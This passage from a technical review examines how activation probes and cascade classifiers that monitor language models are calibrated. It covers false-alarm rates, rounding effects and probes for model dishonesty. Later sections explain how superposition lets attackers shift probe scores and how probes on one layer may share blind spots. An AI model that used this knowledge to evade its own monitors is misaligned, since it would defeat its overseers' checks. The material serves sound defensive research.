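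In the same test, three other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20% at thresholds meant to keep the rate at or below 10%. The activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases Gao used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so distribution shift is the likely explanation.

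The probe with the higher AUROC can perform worse at the false-alarm rate an operator will accept. Gao retrained the refusal probe to optimize its ranking of cases only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The experiment was exploratory and used cases whose results Gao had already seen. A separate version aimed at a 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

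### How many cases it takes to set a threshold

The planted-instruction test was small. The monitor caught none of 38 targets and raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases, which is compatible with a true recall of up to 9% and a true false-alarm rate of 11% to 29%. Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 targets, and so labels the result as having insufficient support.

Recall also depends on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated the combined monitor's recall at the 10% budget using one attempt per case instead of ten, it ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which attempt was used. The test covered one type of attack and one layer of one fairly small model, so it can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

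An operator also needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The most cautious threshold the data allows is the highest score among these cases. The false-alarm rate will still exceed 5% if all of them score below the level that 5% of all harmless cases exceed. For m cases, the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59.

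The same calculation gives 29 harmless cases for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. An operator needs at least that many to set any usable threshold, but having them doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything. With more cases, the operator can lower the threshold and keep the same confidence. For a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases and at the twelfth-highest with 372.

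The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They must also resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. If they don't, adding more like them won't help, as the planted-instruction test shows.

Gao's fourth test was on an agent that operates business software through a web browser. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, too few even for the 10% false-alarm budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been accurate, but it would not have measured how often the monitor flags harmless cases when a threshold is in use.

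### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, gives error rates for probes that detect requests for cyberattack help in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because many harmless ones look similar, such as a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its error rates. They weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, and 25 times as heavily as the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, harmless requests outnumber them about 100,000 to 1, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

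They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on both short and long ones. The long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. In the harmful versions, the attack request came before the code, after it, or just before its final part. Each row below uses one threshold throughout.

| How the monitor combines tokens | Ordinary short inputs flagged | Ordinary long inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
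|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Attention probe, highest rolling mean | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

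Averaging dilutes a short attack in a long input. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they contribute about 1/9,000 of the mean. Because an attention probe's learned token weights add up to 1, hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens in a long input can outweigh a few very relevant ones.

MultiMax avoids dilution by taking the highest score instead. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a vector yₜ, and then computes

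score = Σ maxₜ (vᵢ · yₜ),

where the sum runs over several learned directions vᵢ and the maximum over all tokens t. This caught almost every long attack but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long inputs, and a version with 20 directions flagged 82%. A maximum over 900,000 tokens has far more chances to find a wrongly high score than a maximum over a few hundred, which is the same compounding as with repeated readings.

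The researchers selected a compromise between the two for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted mean over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these means. This reduces the influence of any one stray token and prevents the rest of the input from diluting an attack. With this change, a probe trained only on short inputs did nearly as well on long ones as a probe trained on both. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

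The two linear probes show that error rates can depend heavily on factors other than overlap. Both probes had the same training and used the same layer, and they differed only in how they combined the token scores. Changing that method cut misses on long attacks from 99% to under 2%, but raised false alarms on long inputs from 0.5% to 13.6%. Overlap may still cause some of those false alarms, because an input of 900,000 tokens is likely to contain some unusual combinations of features.

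Even the selected probe would be a poor basis for blocking requests. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of the harmless security questions. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

The researchers therefore combined the probe with a language model in a *cascade* with two thresholds. The cascade classifies a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the requests in between. When the probe sent about 8% of requests to the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. A cascade could also outperform the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and most overlap,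 so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a cascade that protects Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the whole exchange, including Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

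The probe joins a token's activations from all layers of the model into one long vector and takes a single inner product with it. Probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. A longer vector could make it easier for a probe to cancel overlaps between features, but the study didn't test whether this explains the improvement.

During training, the probe averages its scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one token with a wrongly high score doesn't get a whole exchange flagged. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it needs only one stored number. Averaging does little to reduce interference that persists through a passage.

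A further change deals with the labels, which apply to whole exchanges although the probe has to make a decision at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared beginning, since half of the examples that start this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by

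weightₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ),

where sₜ is the smoothed score at token t and the sum runs over all tokens u in the exchange. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can give the harmless beginning a low score at almost no cost, but pays a heavy penalty for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

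To compare classifiers fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks succeeded against the probe. An attack counted as successful only if Claude gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it. Some attacks may not have produced a harmful answer, so the probe could have missed more than 1.4% of the harmful answers.

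The 0.1% refusal rate also depends on the traffic. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate language-model classifiers did, even though all had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A laboratory worker could therefore get many more false alarms than the average user.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the full cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic.

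Out of a million requests, that means 55,000 would go to the second stage and the system would refuse 500. If 10 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, 2% of its refusals would be correct. The probe helps the second stage by raising the share of harmful requests from 1 in 100,000 to as much as 1 in 5,500, but the harmless requests that remain are the ones that look most suspicious.

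A cascade uses the compute of its first stage plus f times the compute of its second, where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. A probe takes almost no compute, so with a probe as the first stage and f at 5.5%, the cascade uses about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

The probe's main benefit was this saving in compute, rather than fewer false alarms. The 0.05% rate is well below the 0.38% Anthropic reported for an earlier system in 2025, but a cascade with a small language model as its first stage flagged only 0.036%, using about eight times as much compute as the cascade with the probe. The probe did add some information of its own. On attack attempts, its scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier corrected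 more errors than combining two classifiers.

### Figures from later in 2026

According to Anthropic's mid-2026 system cards, when a cybersecurity classifier triggers in Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept the same safeguards but began to allow requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes a two-stage design like the one mentioned earlier for Claude Fable 5.1. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers' trigger rate on FrontierBench, a test of the model's abilities, fell from 42% to 5%.

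Most of those triggers were probably false alarms, since the benchmark measures ability and its users aren't attacking anyone. Rates of 42% and 5% are far above the 0.05% that Anthropic had measured in general traffic with its weapons classifier, so an average over all users is a poor estimate of the rate for those who do technical work. Once Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code, some requests that the monitor used to target no longer counted as harmful, so the drop may not mean that the monitor became more accurate.

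### Rounding errors

The same monitor can classify the same request differently because of rounding. A GPU rounds as it adds numbers, so the sum can depend on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests the GPU processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect with 768 probes on three language models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

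When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs. When they read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% changed. Most of this increase occurred because rounding sometimes changes which token the model generates, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Verdicts at the twentieth token changed in 12.9% of examples where the two answers had diverged, but in only 0.15% of those where the recorded tokens matched.

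The number format also affects how reproducible results are. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests processed together altered at least one of the first twenty tokens in 25% of examples. With 32-bit numbers, the same change altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

These verdict changes mostly cancel out in overall accuracy because they go in both directions about equally often. At the twentieth token, accuracy differed between runs by 0.31 percentage points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate changed by at most 0.34 points. Rounding therefore does little harm to a monitor's average performance, but when an operator reruns a flagged conversation, the alarm may not recur.

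Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes, because they have harder targets and stricter thresholds. The experiments also processed at most 16 requests at a time, which is few for a commercial service.

Gemma-3-4B failed more seriously in float16, a different 16-bit format. Some of its activations became too large to represent, and the activations at three of the four layers Khatri recorded turned into "not a number" values. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as greater than a threshold, so a monitor that read it would raise no alarms unless the developer had added a check.

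### Training with few positive examples

Developers often have many harmless examples but few examples of what a probe should detect, especially for rare behaviour such as a model deceiving its users. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with 1 to 10 target examples and tested whether it is better to add many harmless examples or to keep the two groups equal in size. They used two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

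Adding many harmless examples usually helped. For the five best types of probe, it raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. One likely reason is that a probe can learn which other features to ignore from hundreds of harmless examples but not from a few. With 50 to 150 target examples, the gain fell to 1.5 points on spam but was about 4 on dishonesty.

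The benefit didn't carry over fully to a new kind of text. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at the 1% rate by 3 points. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that the examples helped.

They also had a language model write more spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised recall by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, probably because they started to learn the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so ten examples of a subtler behaviour may not train as good a probe.

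A developer with so few targets also can't use the same ones to both train the monitor and measure its recall. If a monitor catches all of 3 held-out targets, the developer can be 95% confident only that its recall is above 37%. Catching 10 out of 10 raises that figure to 74%. Showing that recall is at least 95%, with the same confidence, would require catching 59 independent targets without a miss. Certifying a 5% false-alarm rate takes the same number of harmless cases.

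## Do shared directions make a monitor easier to fool?

Overlapping directions make small artificial networks easier to fool. The evidence for image networks is mixed, and we don't yet know whether activation monitors have the same weakness.

### How slight changes add up

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would see no relevant difference. For instance, adding a faint pattern to a photo of a cat can make an image classifier label it "truck". Researchers discovered such inputs more than a decade ago and still disagree about what causes them.

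Superposition is one possible reason a monitor can be fooled. Without it, a readout for one feature has a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on every other, so only the target feature can change the score. Elhage and colleagues point out that with superposition, the weights look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where the small weights come from interference. An attacker can then shift the score by changing features unrelated to the target.

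Suppose ε is 0.05, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker changes the strength of many other features by 0.03 each. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0015. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, as interference does in ordinary texts, but an attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight so the shifts add up.

| Features changed | Typical shift, random signs | Shift, matching signs |
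|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 2.4 |

With 400 features, the score rises from 0 to 0.6 and crosses the threshold, although the target is still absent and no feature has changed by more than 0.03.

The maximum shift in a monitor's score grows with the number of features per dimension. If m features are spread evenly over n dimensions and each readout uses its feature's own direction, the squares of a readout's weights on the features add up to m/n. A change of length L in the feature values can then shift the score by at most L√(m/n), so the maximum shift is twice as large with four features per dimension as with one.

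Gorton and Lewis explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that networks can learn negative biases that cancel small amounts of interference, but an attacker can make the total interference large enough to exceed the bias. In a network with several layers, the resulting false activations also feed into the next layer, where they can cause further interference.

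More training data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues note that even with unlimited data, the network that reconstructs sparse features best uses superposition.

### Changing the overlap in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on toy networks with a ReLU output, like the ones described earlier. They allowed attacks to change an input by up to 10% of the average input's length. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

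They first tried to find attacks by gradient search, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the error. This worked poorly for very sparse features because most ReLUs were at zero and provided no gradient. So they calculated the best attack on each feature from the network's weights and used the most damaging one.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were present, from always to 10% of the time. When they attacked each model by adding a little noise and then taking one gradient step, vulnerability again rose with superposition. With the calculated attacks, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

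Changing how often features are present also changes the inputs used to test the model, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the sparse models look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active and able to transmit an attack.

They also tested whether the effect runs the other way, using *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked examples as well as ordinary ones. At a given sparsity, this made the models less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In a pair of models they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

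Vulnerability didn't depend only on the number of features per dimension. It dipped when the features formed pairs of opposites, where each feature interferes with only one other. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others.

### Which attacks succeed and transfer

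*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the correct answer is known after any change to the input. Each input contains several numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

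If the matrix E turns the input into an activation, and w₁ and w₂ are the readout directions for two classes, the attack that most increases the first class's lead over the second is proportional to

Eᵀ(w₁ − w₂).

This attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction and w₁ − w₂, so it can change numbers that belong to a third class. Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this attack, compared with about 0 for random changes.

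Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, whether or not the class directions overlap, so a gradient search should find something close to it.

Experiments that changed the overlap are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they trained networks with one class's direction forced to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged. But no experiment removed all overlap from a network with more classes than dimensions, which is the situation a real model is in.

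Overlap may also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. When the input numbers were independent, different training runs arranged the class directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations among all the classes led every run to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Attacks can transfer even when one network's arrangement is a rotated version of the other's, because the best attack depends only on the inner products between directions.

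### Mixed evidence from image networks

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in an ordinary trained network, so researchers rely on indirect measures. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several versions of the image classifier ResNet18, each adversarially trained against attacks of a different size. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues note that they didn't rule out other reasons for the lower error. The experiment also tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse.

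Attacked images also activated more latents. In the network's last stage, a strong attack with many gradient steps raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect this if strong attacks work through many interfering features, but an SAE may also need more latents to reconstruct any activation unlike those it was trained on.

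Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can make a network more robust while increasing its number of features. They estimated this number from how evenly the total activation was spread over an SAE's latents. By their formula, four latents with equal shares count as four features, but four latents count as about 1.2 features if one of them has 97% of the total.

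Adversarial training increased this count by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, early layers lost up to half of their features, while late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must give up superposition to become robust. Interference could still cause vulnerability, because a network could store more features in an arrangement that is harder to attack, and counting features wouldn't reveal the change in arrangement.

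Stevinson and colleagues tested their account on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16.

Shi and colleagues report that the classifiers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as that layer got wider. If overlap in the layer were the main weakness, widening it should have made the classifiers much harder to fool. The weakness could come from overlap in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

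### Other explanations of adversarial examples

An older explanation, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015, is that networks behave almost linearly and their inputs have many entries. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 entries, so if a readout gives each one a weight of 1 or −1, changing every entry by 0.01 can shift the score by about 31. The arithmetic is the same as in the superposition account, but the small changes add up over input entries instead of features, so this can happen in a network that stores only one feature.

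Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely on *non-robust features*, which are patterns that predict the correct label but that a small change to the input can erase or reverse. For example, a faint texture might be common in photos of cats. A classifier that uses this texture can detect it perfectly and still be easy to fool, because a small change to the photo can remove it.

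*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines this explanation with superposition. Elimadi trained toy models on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, the models kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. Adversarial training might therefore reduce superposition simply because it leaves fewer features to store.

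However, the design made this result likely. The strong features had values of up to 6 and the weak ones never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks had a length of about 1. An attack could therefore outweigh any weak feature, and keeping that feature would have helped the model little. Non-robust features in real images may be harder to separate from robust ones.

A newer explanation is that a classifier assigns each class a much larger region of the input space than real images of that class occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier assigned more than 90% confidence to a given class, such as a cat. They repeated this many times. For a standard classifier with 3,072 input entries, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10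 for real photographs of one class. A region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so almost any image is close to one that the classifier classifies as a cat.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust, but even the most robust had regions with far more dimensions than real photographs. This correlation doesn't explain why the regions have so many dimensions. Superposition could be one reason, so the two explanations may both be correct. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

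### Monosemantic features and random noise

If polysemantic features make a classifier fragile, monosemantic features, which each respond to a single concept, might make it more robust. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared linear classifiers trained on three sets of features from ImageNet-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes. The first set came from an ordinary network trained without labels, and the second from an SAE trained on that network's output. The third came from a network trained like the first, except that its outputs couldn't be negative, which makes them sparser and more specific.

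| Features | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, 90% of training labels wrong | Accuracy, strong noise in test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 66.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1% | 45.7% | 30.7% |
| Non-negative network | 66.8% | 48.1% | 33.3% |

The more specific features did better under both kinds of noise and about as well on clean data. They were only relatively monosemantic, though. On average, the most common class made up 12.3% of the images that activated a unit in the non-negative network, 7.2% in the SAE, and 1.0% in the ordinary network. The features also differed in sparsity, so the gains may not come from having fewer meanings per unit.

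The SAE's advantage was large only with extreme label noise, and was between 0.6 and 3.7 percentage points when 10% to 60% of labels were wrong. In language models, Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from latents with up to half of the training labels flipped. The two findings are compatible, partly because label noise does less damage when there are many classes. With 100 classes and 90% of labels wrong, the correct label is still about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one, whereas with two classes, flipping half of the labels at random removes all the information.

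Robustness to random noise is also weak evidence of robustness to an attacker. In the earlier example with 400 features, random changes typically shifted the score by 0.03, while deliberately chosen changes of the same size shifted it by 0.6.

### What carries over to monitors

Testers have evaded activation monitors, including the Gemini probes described earlier, but no study appears to have tied such a failure to polysemanticity. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) note that very little empirical research addresses what polysemanticity means for the safety of language models. In their experiments, features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions could influence a language model's output in place of one another. They did not measure the score of any monitor.

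Many small changes can add up to a large shift in a linear probe's score, just as they can in an image classifier's output. If a layer stores a million features (m) in 4,096 dimensions (n), √(m/n) is about 16. A change spread over all the features could shift a probe's score about 16 times as far as a change of the same length in the target feature alone.

An attack through text probably can't come close to this limit. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but can change text only by whole tokens, and each new token may affect many features strongly. The text also has to keep its meaning, or the model will no longer give the answer the attacker wants. The worst-case bounds discussed earlier show that harmful combinations of features exist, but not that usable text can produce them. Nobody has measured how much of the factor of 16 remains under these constraints.

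Removing the overlap wouldn't make a probe impossible to fool either. A linear probe divides the activation space into two halves, one that raises an alarm and one that doesn't. The distance from an activation to the boundary is

|score − threshold| / length of the probe vector,

which doesn't depend on how many features overlap. If a target text scores 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the probe vector has length 1, an activation change of length 0.5 is enough to cause a miss. What overlap changes is which features can produce that shift. Without overlap, a probe that reads only its target can miss it only if the model represents the target more weakly. With overlap, unrelated features can hide a target that the model represents just as strongly as before.

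Flawed training data can make a probe just as easy to fool. The probe that confused "harmful" with "command" misses a harmful request phrased as a statement, even though the two directions are perpendicular. A successful evasion alone is therefore not evidence of overlap. Researchers would need to check whether the target feature was still as strong in the texts that evaded the probe, and whether interference from unrelated features lowered the score. The retraining test described earlier could show whether better data would fix the failure.

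If overlap does matter, several monitors on the same layer could share the weakness, because they read the same feature directions. Stevinson and colleagues' 98% transfer rate came from separate networks with nearly the same arrangement of features, and two probes on one model read exactly the same arrangement. The probes' vectors can still differ, so an operator who adds a second probe as a safeguard should measure how often both miss the same attack.

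## What reduces errors caused by overlap?

Adding well-chosen harmless examples to a probe's training data has the clearest effect in reducing false alarms, but it mostly fixes the kinds of error the developer has thought of. Requiring several detectors to agree also reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Non-linear readouts and better dictionaries can in principle resolve overlaps that a linear probe cannot, though their measured gains in language models have been small.

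### Requiring detectors to agree

Requiring two detectors that read different directions to agree can reduce false alarms, because a combination of features that wrongly sets off one may not set off the other. Suppose each detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. If their errors are independent, both flag the same harmless case only 0.01% of the time, but they both flag only 81% of the targets. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations with 100 targets, requiring agreement cuts false alarms from 99 to about 1 and targets caught from 90 to 81. Precision rises from 48% to 99%.

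| Rule, with independent errors | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 90% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 81% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 99% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 97% |

Two detectors on the same layer are unlikely to be independent, because both read the same sum of features. If each has a false-alarm rate of p and the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the rate at which both raise one is

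p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 1%, a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint rate of 0.11%, which is 11 times the rate for independent detectors. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5%, so the second detector removes only half of the false alarms.

The correlation between detectors' false alarms depends on which overlaps they share. Suppose detector A overlaps by 0.6 with "happy" and not at all with "legal", detector B has the reverse, and both have a threshold of 0.5. A happy text sets off only A and a legal text sets off only B, so requiring both detectors to agree removes these false alarms. A text that is both happy and legal still sets off both. If both detectors overlapped by 0.6 with "happy", requiring agreement would not remove the false alarms on happy texts.

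Averaging the two scores is a weaker safeguard than the agreement rule. A happy text with strength 2 scores 1.2 on A and 0 on B. The average of 0.6 raises an alarm, but the agreement rule doesn't.

An operator can measure how correlated two detectors are by running both on the same harmless traffic. A classifier that reads the text may pair well with a probe, as in Anthropic's cascade.

### Combining latents

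Several polysemantic latents can together make a selective detector, as long as their unrelated meanings differ. Each ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so a monitor that requires all of them to fire raises an alarm only where those regions intersect.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* shows that a finite set of ReLU latents can separate a concept perfectly only if no harmless example lies inside, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region that contains all the targets. For example, if a harmless text's activation lies midway between those of two target texts, any ReLU latent that fires on both targets also fires on the harmless text, so no combination of such latents can exclude it without missing a target.

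In an artificial two-dimensional test, other concepts surrounded the target. One ReLU latent detected the target with an F1 of 0.405, and seven latents together reached 0.887. The gains on real data varied. For photos of tench, a type of fish, requiring five latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, requiring three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

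Requiring an additional latent to fire excluded some harmless examples, but also some targets. In dictionaries with very few active latents, F1 usually fell with each added latent, because each covered a different part of the concept. With somewhat more active latents, F1 rose at first and then fell. A combination's recall can't exceed that of its least sensitive member, so if a "fraud" latent never fires on insurance fraud, requiring a second latent can't recover those cases.

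Combining latents was often unnecessary with Top-K dictionaries. Of the 15 image and review concepts, 13 got their best ReLU score from a combination of latents, but 12 got their best overall score from a single Top-K latent. A Top-K latent fires only if it outranks its competitors, so this competition already sets some of the boundaries that ReLU latents can set only in combination.

A combination can also be hard to label. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent fired on forms of "add" and another on verbs about sorting. The tokens that activated both were mostly words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Other pairs had no recognisable shared meaning, although they fired together far more often than chance. The separate labels don't reliably describe the combination, so an operator has to test the combination itself.

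### Rules over several concepts

A developer can choose which concepts to combine by their meaning instead of searching for them. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for 23 concepts, such as making a threat, taxation and asking someone to click a link, and wrote logical rules over them. The rule for tax scams requires both a threat and taxation. The rule for racist content requires that the model is creating content, that ethnic identity is a topic, and that there is either a threat or hate speech. A harmless conversation about an ethnic group's history has the topic but not the other parts, so it shouldn't satisfy the rule.

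The detector is a small recurrent network that reads the outputs of the model's attention layers. To collect training data, the researchers had the model revise short texts while thinking about one concept at a time. The detector gives each concept a probability at each token, and a rule fires once all of its required concepts have appeared somewhere in the conversation.

For rules that require several concepts together, Rozenfeld and colleagues also offer a continuous score, the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3, while their ordinary average would be 0.5. One missing concept therefore lowers the score a lot, even if another is very strong.

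They tested nine categories of misuse with Mistral-7B, using 500 harmless but closely related dialogues for each. The rules flagged 0% of the harmless dialogues, after rounding, in seven categories and 2% in the other two. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 7% on average and 35% in the phishing category. The rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged) of 0.96, which implies that they caught about 92% of the misuse.

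The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of rules, because the category classifier was trained only on misuse dialogues. Adding harmless dialogues on the same subjects might have trained it to ignore the subject. The low rates also seem to depend on the set-up. In a separate test of which activations to read, the same design flagged 14% of the harmless dialogues about online shopping and 9% of those about ethnicity.

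The rules flagged 0.8% of ordinary conversations in one collection and 8.8% in another, UltraChat. Some rules are probably too broad for such conversations. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that electoral politics is a topic, so it could fire on a school essay about an election. The rules can also combine concepts from unrelated parts of a conversation, because they usually cover the whole of it.

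The detector adds less than 1% to the time per token. Most of the work is writing rules and training examples, though the researchers built a tool that has a language model draft both. Rules also create predictable misses. For example, the tax rule misses a tax scam that relies on flattery instead of threats, unless the detector wrongly detects a threat.

### Adding products of neurons

A linear probe can't detect both forms of a target when they lie in opposite directions. Suppose a model stores "phishing" as 1 and "malware" as −1 along a single dimension, h, and an operator wants to detect either. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 on h catches phishing but misses malware. A threshold of 0.5 on h² catches both, because h² is 1 when either is present alone and 0 when neither is. It still misses a text that contains both, because the two values cancel to 0 before squaring.

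*Truncated polynomial classifiers* extend a linear probe with terms of this kind. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average a prompt's activations over its tokens to get a vector h, and compute

score = b + w · h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 up to the chosen order, at most 5, and r runs over 64 learned directions for each k. Expanding the squared terms gives products of pairs of neurons, and the cubed terms give products of three. Such a product can contribute to the score only when all of its neurons are nonzero.

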